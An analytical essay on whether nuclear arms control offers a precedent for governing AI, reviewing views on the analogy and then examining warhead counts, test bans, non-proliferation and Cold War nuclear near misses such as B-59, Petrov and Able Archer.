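AI does badly on most of these tests. A ban on gas is a clear rule, but Scharre and Lamberth compare a ban on AI to a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization". A missile guided by AI can look the same as one without it, and its owner can change the software after inspectors leave. Many countries and companies have access to the technology. Its military value is uncertain, but governments think it may be large, and they may not grasp how horrible AI weapons are until someone uses them, as happened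 with gas and the atomic bomb. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) opens with AI's potential to make a state much more powerful. By Scharre and Lamberth's criteria, that potential is the most serious obstacle to any agreement.

Scharre and Lamberth still think states could restrict particular military uses of AI, much as governments banned some products of industrial chemistry without banning chemistry itself. They regard the industrial weapons of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, rather than nuclear weapons, as the closest precedent for AI. The leading powers held arms control meetings in 17 different years between 1874 and 1938, with modest results.

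The study appeared in October 2022 and deals with military AI, so it does not directly address a race to build more capable general systems, but its criteria can still be applied to one. A ceiling on the compute used to train a model would be a clearer line than "no AI", and few companies can afford to train at the frontier. Both conditions look more favorable than they do for AI in general, but the military and economic value that states would give up looks like a bigger obstacle.

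### Keeping parts of the precedent

A third group thinks nuclear history is useful even if its treaties will not transfer. Hatz's review is the fullest statement of this view. She searched academic databases, a preprint server and the wider web for English-language works that use nuclear history, strategy or institutions to offer lessons for AI. She then added works cited in those she found, and sorted all 43 by the problem they address.

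Some parts of the nuclear precedent concern the early development of a dangerous technology. Zaidi and Dafoe find that between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive, such as handing control of the bomb to an international body. Others concern strategy between rival states. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which no state tries to dominate through superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage its AI infrastructure.

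Studies of international institutions often discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency, but most conclude that governments should not copy it directly. The studies most hopeful about the nuclear precedent concern safety rules within a single country. Several of these draw on the regulation of nuclear power stations, where an operator must show in advance that risks are below a set limit.

Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful in three ways even if AI and nuclear weapons are not closely alike. It provides concepts, as deterrence theory did for Hendrycks and colleagues, and warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. It also widens the range of options that people will discuss, because an idea is harder to dismiss as fantasy if presidents once took it seriously.

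This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it sets a low bar. If a nuclear policy that would fail for AI counts as a useful warning, the comparison is useful however different the technologies are. Hatz also left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or making recommendations, which probably excluded some of the analogy's critics. More importantly, a concept or a warning is no reason to expect AI rivals to reach an agreement, let alone keep it.

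*Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, an essay on an RWTH Aachen University website, challenges the critics' account of nuclear history. Röhrlich, a University of Vienna historian who studies the International Atomic Energy Agency, denies that nuclear technology had a hard line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line was. Governments settled it through political, legal and technical negotiation, and adopted the controls they could accept, which were not always the most reliable. She also thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded leaders to stop the spread of the bomb.

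Her argument weakens the objection based on AI's general use but does not remove it. The lack of an agreed line in AI may only mean that nobody has negotiated one. But nuclear negotiators could argue about physical activities, such as how far a country had enriched its uranium, while AI negotiators would need a measurable substitute, and a model's danger may not follow the amount of compute that went into it.

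Others keep different parts of the precedent. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* accepts the comparison as a warning about concentrated power. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that eventually harms millions, though less directly, through people who misuse it. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) draw the lesson from nuclear history that governing a technology at home is harder and more urgent than building an international framework. If so, campaigners are wrong to begin with a treaty between Washington and Beijing.

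### The cruxes

The three positions are not clearly separate on every question. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws warnings for AI from arms control itself, beginning with the 1963 deadlock over a full test ban. People who value the nuclear precedent also disagree about whether rivals should be evenly matched. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) warns that a large AI lead might let one country disarm another without devastating retaliation, which would end mutual vulnerability. *The AI Trilemma*, by Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that somewhat stronger Chinese AI might even be stabilising.

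In Stafford and colleagues' model, by contrast, close competition is especially dangerous. Both views could be right, because parity may discourage an attack once the systems exist but encourage haste while companies are still building them.

| Claim | Who affirms it | Who denies or doubts it | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements restrained the nuclear race | Fujimoto and Benz; ControlAI, in part | The essay republished by Minval Politika, on the spread of weapons | Whether governments gave up weapons they would otherwise have built |
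| Good management, more than luck, prevented nuclear war | Klyman and Piliero, who credit dialogue | The same essay; ControlAI; OpenAI, in part | How close the near misses came, and what stopped them |
| A visible danger brings rivals to agreement | Kissinger and Allison, once neither side can escape it | Röhrlich, on Hiroshima | What governments did after the Cuban crisis and after the AI incidents of 2026 |
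| Rivals could see and count AI development well enough | Baker, if verification focuses on chips | Horowitz and Kahn, on controlling chips; Scharre and Lamberth, on software | How reliably outsiders can find data centres and trace chips |
| Governments can restrain a technology that companies build for civilian markets | Ferguson, given outside assessment and a legal backstop | Horowitz and Kahn, on stopping its spread | Whether export controls and company commitments hold when they cost money |
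| AI rivals would gain by keeping an agreement | *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, on avoiding loss of control | Kluth, because each must assume the other could cheat; Dodge and Hochberg | Whether leaders believe that winning is possible and safe |
| Rivals would have time to respond to a breakout, a secret or sudden advance by a party to the agreement | Horowitz and Kahn, by implication, for AI short of superintelligence | People who expect AI to accelerate its own improvement | How fast a lead grows, compared with the time needed to notice it and act |

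## Did agreements bound the nuclear arms race?

Four obvious measures of whether agreements bounded the nuclear arms race are the numbers of warheads, nuclear tests, countries with the bomb and nuclear wars. An agreement succeeded on a given measure if the number ended up lower than it would have been without the agreement. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the nearest substitute is to compare the years before and after an agreement, then ask what else changed at the time.

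The agreements had uneven results. They ended most radioactive fallout from tests and abolished one class of missile, but the first ceilings did not stop the world's stockpile from growing, and many of the later cuts came without a treaty.

### Warheads before and after the treaties

The US figures below come from the government's own year-by-year list, published in the Department of Defense's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010). The Soviet Union never released such a list, so the Soviet figures are estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, as reproduced in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table from CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition.

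| Year | What happened | US warheads | Soviet or Russian warheads (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 28,133 | 4,238 |
| 1967 | US total peaks | 31,255 | 8,339 |
| 1972 | SALT I | 26,516 | 14,478 |
| 1979 | SALT II signed | 24,138 | 27,935 |
| 1986 | Soviet total peaks | 23,317 | 45,000 |
| 1987 | INF Treaty signed | 23,575 | 43,000 |
| 1991 | START I signed | 19,008 | 35,000 |
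| 1994 | START I takes effect | 10,979 | 29,000 |
| 2009 | START I expires | 5,113 | 13,000 |

The two columns are not quite comparable because the American figures leave out retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, while the later Soviet and Russian figures appear to include them. The Brookings Institution's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998) puts the retired Soviet warheads at 4,277 in 1986. Without them, the Soviet peak is still in 1986, at about 40,700 warheads, but the apparent one-year jump of almost 6,000 mostly disappears.

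The American nuclear stockpile peaked in 1967, five years before any treaty limited it, and had fallen by 17 percent by 1971. It then rose again, reaching 28,537 warheads in 1974, two years after SALT I.

The Soviet warhead total kept climbing for 14 years after SALT I and roughly tripled. It grew by an average of about 1,230 warheads a year in the five years before the agreement, and by about 1,900 a year from 1972 to 1985. SALT I set the first ceiling but never limited warheads, so the faster growth does not show that the agreement made the race worse.

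### What SALT I did not count

SALT I limited launchers, meaning silos for land-based missiles and launch tubes on submarines. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the land-based ceilings as 1,054 silos for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, the numbers they already had. The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads a missile could carry.

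This was a serious omission, because both countries were learning to put several warheads on one missile. A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, releases its warheads on different courses so that each can hit a separate target. A country that replaced 100 single-warhead missiles with 100 missiles carrying ten warheads each would add 900 warheads but, under SALT I's rules, no launchers.

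At the end of 1987 the Soviet Union had 1,392 land-based intercontinental missiles, fewer than SALT I had allowed. They carried about 6,850 warheads, nearly five each.

SALT was due to open in the autumn of 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed it for a year. According to the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*, the United States successfully tested MIRVs during that year, five years ahead of the Soviet Union. The article attributes the absence of any limit on MIRVs to the delay. A country with a five-year lead has little reason to bargain it away. The lead did not last, and many Soviet missiles were larger than American ones, so they could carry more warheads.

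*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), a study of the Soviet missile programme, says that SALT II limited MIRVs only moderately and that the growth in Soviet warheads helped prompt a massive American build-up in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The gap in the first agreement therefore contributed to the next round of the race.

MIRVs account for only part of the Soviet increase, however. In late 1987 the Soviet Union had about 11,300 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers, out of an estimated 43,000. Even if it had added all 11,300 after SALT I, they would explain only 40 percent of the growth since 1972. Much of the rest must have been shorter-range, naval or air-defence weapons, which neither SALT agreement covered. This division is rough because, as Brookings warns, estimates of Soviet non-strategic weapons are very uncertain.

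SALT I may have limited the growth of the Soviet land-based missile force. During the talks, that force grew from around 1,000 missiles to around 1,500, and the Soviet Union was deploying about 200 a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1*. At that rate, it would have added another 1,000 over the agreement's five-year term. Instead, it stayed under its ceiling, though it might have stopped near that level anyway because it was about to put more warheads on each missile. The United States had not added any long-range missiles since 1967, so the ceiling on silos did not constrain it.

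### Where the cuts came from

The INF Treaty of 1987 was the first to remove a large number of existing weapons. By Glaser's count, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Moscow probably would not have scrapped more than twice as many as its rival without getting an agreement in return. But the treaty did not cover the missiles' warheads. Kristensen and Norris (2013) point out in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that arms control agreements have traditionally not required anyone to destroy warheads and have ignored those in storage.

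START I made deeper cuts in long-range forces. Glaser puts the required reduction in deployed systems at 40 percent, although the figure depends on the starting point. The treaty limited each country to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. From 1990 levels, that meant a cut of about 35 percent for the Soviet Union, which had 2,448, and 13 percent for the United States, which had 1,847.

Sources differ on how much credit the treaties deserve for the overall fall in warheads. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Total Inventory* (2017) attributes many of the American reductions to agreements with Russia. Kristensen and colleagues are more doubtful. They say that officials often credit current or recent agreements, although most of the world's reduction happened in the 1990s. START I also dates from the 1990s, so the timing alone doesn't show how much treaties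 contributed. The yearly American figures are more informative. The table divides the fall from the 1967 peak to September 2023, when the stockpile stood at 3,748 according to NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads.

| Period | US warheads at start and end | Share of the whole decline |
|---|---|---|
| 1967–1989, up to the fall of the Berlin Wall | 31,255 to 22,217 | 33% |
| 1989–1994, up to START I taking effect | 22,217 to 10,979 | 41% |
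| 1994–2002, START I in force | 10,979 to 10,457 | 2% |
| 2002–2009, START I in force, with the Moscow Treaty from 2003 | 10,457 to 5,113 | 19% |
| 2009–2023, mostly under New START | 5,113 to 3,748 | 5% |

Almost three quarters of the decline came before START I took effect in December 1994. Some of the later decline coincided with the Moscow Treaty, signed in 2002, which limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads. The largest one-year drop, 5,300 warheads, came between September 1991 and September 1992. In September 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service without waiting for negotiations, and Mikhail Gorbachev made similar pledges a week later. The pledges were not legally binding and did not provide for inspections. The American stock of short-range nuclear weapons fell by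 about 90 percent between September 1991 and 2009, according to the U.S. Department of Defense.

The table still slightly understates the effect of START I. Both governments signed it in 1991 and could prepare for its limits before it took effect. It also applied to deployed weapons, while the table counts the whole stockpile. Kristensen and Norris describe how both countries have moved more and more warheads from active forces into reserve since the Cold War. A warhead in a storage bunker is much less dangerous in a crisis than one on a missile, even though it could be put back on a missile later.

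### Fewer clouds, more tests

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 has the clearest before-and-after record, and testing increased after it was signed. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 2,056 tests by eight countries since 1945. Its yearly totals add up to 600 tests by the end of 1963 and 1,456 since. The average rose from about 32 a year between 1945 and 1963 to about 52 a year between 1964 and 1990.

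The treaty changed where the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested. They had carried out 455 tests in the atmosphere before it, and they carried out none there afterwards. France and China refused to sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. All 23 of China's atmospheric tests came after the treaty, because China only began testing in October 1964.

Moving tests underground prevented a great deal of fallout. The United Nations notes that a fully contained underground explosion releases very little, although some tests vented radioactive debris through the ground. The treaty was a large success as a public health measure but a weak limit on the arms race, since most tests were for developing weapons and measuring their effects, and that work could continue underground. Another treaty, in 1974, limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, about ten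 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

An informal pause did more than the treaty to stop testing, but only briefly. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain observed a moratorium from November 1958 to September 1961, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997). The tally shows no tests in 1959 and three in 1960, all French. The Soviet Union then resumed testing, with 59 tests in 1961, and the world total reached 178 in 1962, the highest of any year. This rush of tests more than made up for the pause. A government can leave a moratorium with no legal process and very little notice.

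The moratoria that began in the early 1990s have lasted much longer. The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990 and the United States in September 1992, four years before the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature. India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which has signed the treaty, have conducted all ten tests since then. The treaty has never taken effect, so it cannot have stopped tests by legal force. The Arms Control Association argues that it has helped to create a strong norm against testing. The argument may well hold for China, which signed in 1996 and has not tested since, though it has not ratified the treaty.

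### Kennedy's warning and the spread of the bomb

At a press conference on 21 March 1963, John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four by 1970, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He then said a future president might face a world with as many as 25. He made this conditional with the words "unless we are successful", meaning in the effort to ban nuclear tests, though people often quote it as a failed forecast. He was arguing for a treaty, so he had good reason to describe the alternative in alarming terms.

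By 1975, at most seven countries had nuclear weapons. Six had them when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, counting Israel, which is usually thought to have built its first weapons by then. Four more have built them since then: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. Brookings reports that South Africa had dismantled its weapons by July 1991, which leaves nine nuclear states today. Glaser points out that the 2010s were the first decade since the Second World War with no new nuclear state. The spread of nuclear weapons slowed sharply, even though many more countries became rich and skilled enough to build them.

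The NPT's effect is hard to isolate because countries choose whether to belong. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and South Africa joined only after it had dismantled its weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. So no country that joined as a non-nuclear state has openly become a nuclear power while still a member. This could be because the treaty restrains its members, or equally because governments that wanted the bomb stayed out or left.

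Several countries stopped pursuing nuclear weapons because of American protection, American pressure, Israeli air strikes or the cost of a programme, as the *Foreign Affairs* critique of the nuclear analogy argues. A credible American promise of defence probably mattered more to West Germany and Japan than signing any treaty. But these causes often worked together with the NPT. In the 1990s Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan returned the Soviet warheads left on their territory in exchange for money and security assurances, and joined the treaty. Washington would have wanted the warheads moved in any case, and the treaty allowed it to offer the three new states recognised status as non-nuclear-weapon states.

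The treaty should matter most to a government that wants a bomb mainly because a neighbour might build one, since that motive weakens if the neighbour promises to abstain and accepts inspections. It should matter least to a government that fears for its survival and believes it has no dependable ally, as Israel, Pakistan and North Korea each did. The record fits this reasonably well, but ten countries are too few to prove it.

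This kind of comparison is not useful for nuclear war, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, either in the 18 years before the first superpower agreements or in the 63 years after them. Treaties may have lowered the chance of war, but the chance may also have been high and war avoided by luck.

### The Baruch Plan and the seventeen years after it

A fair count of nuclear agreements has to include those that governments wanted but did not get. The first and largest was proposed in March 1946 by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, whose leading thinker was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Under the proposal, no country would own the means of making a bomb. An international authority would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Hatz recounts that Niels Bohr had made similar appeals to Churchill and Roosevelt during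 the war.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. He wanted guaranteed punishment for any country that broke the rules, which the great powers could not veto in the Security Council. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages, and only once the system of control was working. Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946.

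Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first outlaw the bomb and destroy existing ones, all of which were American, and then work out controls. Each government was asking the other to take the risk first. Baruch's plan would have had the Soviet Union open its territory and give up its research while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have had the United States disarm with no way of knowing whether Soviet scientists had stopped work.

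No agreement had bounded the nuclear arms race by the end of 1946. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during talks on the American plan at the UN's Atomic Energy Commission. The first Soviet reactor started up in Moscow on 25 December. On 30 December the Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect, because the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

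Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who blame growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. Better diplomacy might have dealt with the last two, but it's less likely that any American offer would have persuaded Stalin to go without the bomb. Even if the United States had scrapped every bomb it owned, it would still have known how to make them, and that knowledge was the one advantage it could not hand over to an authority.

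The Partial Test Ban came 17 years after Baruch's speech. In those years, the American stockpile grew from about 11 warheads to more than 28,000, and the Soviet Union, Britain and France all tested their first bombs. A 1959 treaty banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica, but no country needed to test there. Six later agreements that set numerical limits took legal effect (SALT I, the ABM Treaty, INF, START I, the Moscow Treaty and New START), and none is in force today.

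### Would they have stopped anyway?

Deterrence is one rival explanation for what restraint there was. When each side could already destroy the other, another thousand warheads made very little difference. This fits the American total, which levelled off in the late 1960s, but not the Soviet total, which kept rising for almost two decades after Moscow had enough weapons to destroy the United States.

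Cost has a similar weakness as an explanation. Warheads and missiles were expensive, and the Soviet Union could afford them much less easily than the United States. But the Soviet build-up continued through years of economic stagnation and ended only under a leader willing to treat the expense as a reason to stop.

Political change best explains the timing of the cuts. Gorbachev took power in 1985, the Soviet stockpile peaked in 1986, and the steepest American cuts came between the fall of the Berlin Wall and 1994. American production of new warheads ended in 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, a year before START I was ready to sign. The end of the Cold War would probably have produced large cuts even without treaties. Treaties may still have helped Gorbachev make cuts, because he could show his generals that the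 Americans were giving something up too.

In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states keep most treaties because most treaties require little of them. They were responding to scholars, notably Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had observed the same high compliance and concluded that punishment matters little. If Downs, Rocke and Barsoom are right, high compliance alone does not show that treaties restrain states, which is a general reason to doubt that agreements bounded the arms race.

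They define an agreement's depth as how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done without the agreement. The deeper the agreement, the more a state can gain by cheating while others comply, so the threatened punishment has to be greater too. If they are right, past compliance is weak evidence of whether states would comply with a deeper agreement.

Much of the nuclear record supports the view that agreements mainly limited what states were already willing to give up. SALT I capped American missile silos at the number the United States had had since 1967. The Baruch Plan, by far the most far-reaching proposal, was never adopted, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never taken effect. When the United States agreed to the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, it could already test underground instead, and it had carried out about 130 underground tests by the end of that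 year. France and China, which still had most of their weapons to develop, declined to sign the treaty.

Two cases fit less well. According to the Arms Control Association's figures, the Soviet Union had conducted only two underground tests when it signed the 1963 treaty, so by agreeing to test only underground, it gave up the method it relied on almost completely. The INF Treaty required both sides to give up even more, and it lasted three decades before it collapsed. Both cases suggest that rivals can sometimes make real sacrifices, although by 1987 the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted to end the rivalry.

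Defenders of the treaties also reply that even if both sides might have stopped near the agreed number anyway, neither could know that the other would. Military planners who have to guess the size of an opponent's arsenal usually guess high and build to counter that estimate. A limit that each side can verify gives planners a number to use instead of a guess, so it can prevent some building even if it forces neither side to change its plans.

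In 2020 US Strategic Command and part of the American intelligence community predicted that Russia's nuclear stockpile would grow significantly over the next decade, driven by short-range weapons that no treaty covers. Kristensen and colleagues have seen no public evidence of the increase so far, and SIPRI agrees that it has not happened. The prediction could still come true by 2030, but for now it looks like the kind of overestimate that a verified ceiling would have prevented, which is a small piece of evidence for such ceilings. Ceilings do not remove every such fear, however. Under SALT I, knowing the number of Soviet silos did not calm American fears about the warheads inside them.

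The end of New START in February 2026 will provide a better test. The United States and Russia could both load more warheads onto missiles they already have. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 1,930 warheads in reserve and that Russia has about 810 for its long-range forces. SIPRI expects both countries to deploy more warheads in the coming years. A quick rise would suggest that the treaty had been limiting deployments, though China's build-up could also explain an American increase. If deployments stay near the old limits for several years without a treaty or inspections, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument will look stronger.

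## What the near misses say about the absence of nuclear war

Historians can count warheads before and after a treaty, but they have no nuclear wars from which to estimate how likely one was. The closest thing to direct evidence is the record of near misses, when something went wrong and was then stopped. Each near miss shows part of how an error could lead to a launch. The important details are how far the error got and whether the next person or machine in line would probably have stopped it too.

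### The submarine B-59, 27 October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union had four diesel submarines near Cuba, all carrying nuclear torpedoes. The American navy planned to drop practice depth charges to make submarines surface, and Washington told Moscow about the plan. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a study of 13 near misses for the London think-tank Chatham House, reports that Moscow did not pass this on to the captains. If depth charges ruptured the hull, or if they came under fire on the surface, the captains' orders allowed them to use a nuclear torpedo without asking Moscow.

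The fullest reconstruction comes from the National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents. On the night of 27 October, B-59 surfaced with exhausted batteries among American ships and aircraft. Planes flew 20 to 30 metres above its conning tower, shone searchlights and fired cannon past it. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower. He saw the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

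That officer would still have had to prepare and fire the weapon, and Lewis and colleagues say that three senior officers on B-59 had to agree first. They did not need approval from Moscow. A nuclear explosion among American warships would have forced John F. Kennedy to choose a response on the most dangerous day of the crisis, although the explosion would not in itself have been a general nuclear war.

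The evidence is weakest on how the captain was stopped from firing. The account of the blocked stairway comes from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine. The B-59 officers who confirm the order did not see the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov spoke publicly about that night only once, in 1997, when he avoided the nuclear question and described the captain's possible mistake as a hypothetical. Lewis and colleagues, relying on another officer, Vadim Orlov, write that Savitsky lost his temper under water as depth charges exploded, and that Arkhipov persuaded him to wait for orders. The accounts agree that a captain wanted to fire and a colleague talked him out of it, but they differ on where and how.

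On the same day, an American spy plane strayed over Soviet territory, and the air force sent two fighters armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles to escort it home. Only the president could authorise the use of these missiles, but each pilot was alone in his cockpit and could have fired by pressing a few buttons.

### The NORAD alarm, 9 November 1979

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, collected data from warning satellites and radars and passed its assessment to other command centres. On 9 November 1979 their screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live warning display. NORAD's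 commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure.

PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning and at least ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president aboard. Officers then checked with the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, some officers had doubted the warning from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm.

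American procedure had three levels of emergency conference call. Officers held the lowest-level call 1,500 to 2,000 times a year, according to a 1980 Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater. The 1979 alarm led to a middle-level call, which brought in senior commanders. Nobody had ever convened the highest-level call, which would have brought in the president. A launch would have required that call, a presidential decision and crews who carried it out.

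The most famous detail of the November 1979 alarm may come from a different alarm. In his memoirs, Robert Gates, later defence secretary, described a 3 a.m. call warning Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when he learned that the other warning systems showed nothing. Gates dated the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) and Lewis and colleagues date it to 3 June 1980.

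The June alarm had a different cause, a failing 46-cent chip. NORAD's computers constantly sent the command centres a count of incoming missiles, normally 000, which let the centres check that the line worked. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Strategic Air Command saw 2 missiles on its screens and then 200, and ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, although the warning sensors showed nothing unusual. NORAD kept the computers running to find the fault, which recurred on 6 June, and the crews started their engines again. NORAD had learned something since November, when it launched fighters, and launched none on either day in June.

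### Petrov's false alarm, 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was covering another officer's shift at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for Soviet warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched five Minuteman missiles. Petrov later explained that a satellite could mistake reflected sunlight for a launch.

Procedure required him to pass a warning of attack to his superiors at once, because the Soviet Union would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate. He doubted the warning because Soviet planners expected a first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and because the system could not detect the missiles' exhaust trails. He reported a false alarm, then waited 15 to 20 minutes to learn whether he was right.

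If Petrov had reported an attack, the General Staff and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, would have had to believe the report before anyone ordered a launch. Lewis and colleagues accept that someone higher up might also have concluded that the alarm was false. They cite Valery Yarynich, a general who had worked in Soviet nuclear command, as saying that such alarms were common. This means the satellites were unreliable, but also that Soviet officers had practice in disbelieving their warnings.

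The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* says Petrov ignored the warnings and told nobody above him. Lewis and colleagues, who cite interviews with Petrov, say he reported the alarm as false. On their account, his superiors knew about the alarm and could have overruled him, so he was a little less alone in the decision than the legend suggests.

### Able Archer, November 1983

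Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in the procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear war. Although no equipment failed, there was a danger that Soviet leaders would mistake the exercise for preparations to attack.

In a 1981 speech that the National Security Archive (2018) found in Ukraine's KGB files, Andropov told the KGB that its "main objective" was not to miss signs of a coming nuclear strike. NATO's exercises in autumn 1983 produced several such signs. In conventional manoeuvres before Able Archer, 170 flights carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. During Able Archer itself, NATO practised new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and some of its staff referred to bomber flights as "strikes". Moscow wrongly told its London agents that American bases had gone on alert.

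The Soviet Union loaded nuclear bombs onto aircraft in Eastern Europe, which it had not done in response to earlier exercises. American commanders usually answered Soviet alerts by raising their own readiness, according to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021). This time Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, chose not to respond, and the exercise ended on schedule. It may also have helped that the White House had earlier taken Ronald Reagan out of the exercise, because his national security adviser worried about how it would look to Moscow.

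No screen showed an attack, so it is hard to say how many steps remained before war. A plausible path had at least three: the Americans match the Soviet alert, Soviet leaders take this as confirmation, and they decide to strike first. An American intelligence review board later concluded that the exercise may have put relations on a "hair trigger", according to the National Security Archive's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015). Some historians think later accounts exaggerate the danger. The Soviet documents are good evidence that some leaders feared an attack, but poor evidence that they were about to launch one.

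### The Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995

Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. In 1962, the Soviet government had similarly received a warning and not passed it on to its submarine captains.

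The alarm went up the chain until officers activated the briefcase from which Boris Yeltsin could authorise a nuclear launch. Within minutes the radars showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. A launch would still have required Yeltsin to give an order and the General Staff and missile crews to carry it out. But by the usual account this alarm reached a head of state, unlike the other four.

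Much of this account comes from Yeltsin, who told reporters the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. Sceptics suspect he exaggerated to look in command during an unpopular war in Chechnya, and they doubt that the Russian military ever mistook a single rocket for an attack.

Chatham House's *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (2022) compares this alarm with the two from 1983, partly to see how much the political climate affects such decisions. The same radar picture would have been much more dangerous in 1983, because Andropov thought an American attack was possible, while Yeltsin had no particular reason to expect one.

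### Luck or safeguards?

Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky. They believe that individuals prevented disaster several times, often by disobeying protocol, and that the risk of accidental nuclear use is higher than most people had thought.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan treated false alarms as "normal accidents", failures that a complex, tightly connected system will produce sooner or later however careful its operators are. Adding safeguards does not always help, because each one is another part that can fail. The message that caused the June 1980 alarms, for example, was itself a check on the line. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan also argued that a false alarm could have gone much worse during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. By blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape, officials avoided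 asking what was wrong with the system.

Tertrais (2017), in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, rejects the idea that luck explains the absence of nuclear war. He reviewed 37 alleged close calls, 12 of them technical incidents, and found that the people in charge of nuclear weapons had nearly always been careful. He judged that few of the cases came anywhere near nuclear use. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, similarly suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

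The two sides disagree partly about whether human judgement counts as a safeguard. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, thought it did. After the June 1980 alarms, he told Carter that there would be more, but that the people reading the data left "no chance" of an irreversible step. If an air force picks sensible officers and one of them sees through a false alarm, the result is luck only if another officer on the same shift might easily have done otherwise.

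The cases differ a good deal by that test. The 1979 alarm supports Tertrais, because the radars would have shown no missiles to whoever was on duty. B-59 supports the pessimists. Arkhipov could have sailed in any of the four submarines, and if the stairway had been clear, Savitsky might have gone below before anyone could call him back. Petrov's case falls in between, since he was filling in for a colleague but had superiors who could also have noticed that an attack with only five missiles made no sense.

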